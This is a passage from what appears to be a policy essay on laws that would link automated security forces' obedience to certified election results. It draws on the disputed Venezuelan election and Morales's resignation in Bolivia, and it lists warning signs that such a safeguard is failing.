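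All five fail in Venezuela's case. González had the better evidence, but the electoral council and the court had both named Maduro the winner, and the OAS had named nobody. The council withheld the detailed results despite signing an agreement that promised the Carter Center's observers full access (Carter Center, 2025). A law could trigger the veto if the council refuses to publish results from each polling station, which would at least have kept automated weapons away from the protests that followed.

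A ruling on who won an election also cannot settle whether a president resigned voluntarily. In Bolivia, Morales resigned after the head of the armed forces suggested it. The law could require a president who resigns during the election period to do so in person before the legislature, and could delay the resignation's effect on the force for several days to give the president time to say that it was forced.

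### Signs that a design is failing

These warning signs are inferences from the cases, as there is no automated force to observe. Most of them would appear before the election:

- The government misses a small obligation to the certifier, such as sending a test set of tally sheets or issuing visas to its staff.
- The president proposes a new list of certifiers, or gives notice of leaving the organisation, after falling behind in the polls.
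- The certifiers cite one another's statements and none of them has arranged to count the votes.
- In an exercise, a signed test message takes more than a day to reach every unit, or machines from different suppliers respond to it differently.
- The government exempts units from the rule, usually starting with the presidential guard or a counter-terrorism force.
- The certifier repeatedly asks for more time, and the extra time always helps the incumbent.
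- Technicians or officers install a manual bypass because they don't trust the certifier.

The obedience law should specify what happens if an independent auditor confirms one of these signs. The safest response is to return the machines' domestic duties to human police and soldiers for that election. The handover has to happen before the vote, while neither candidate knows which of them it will hurt.
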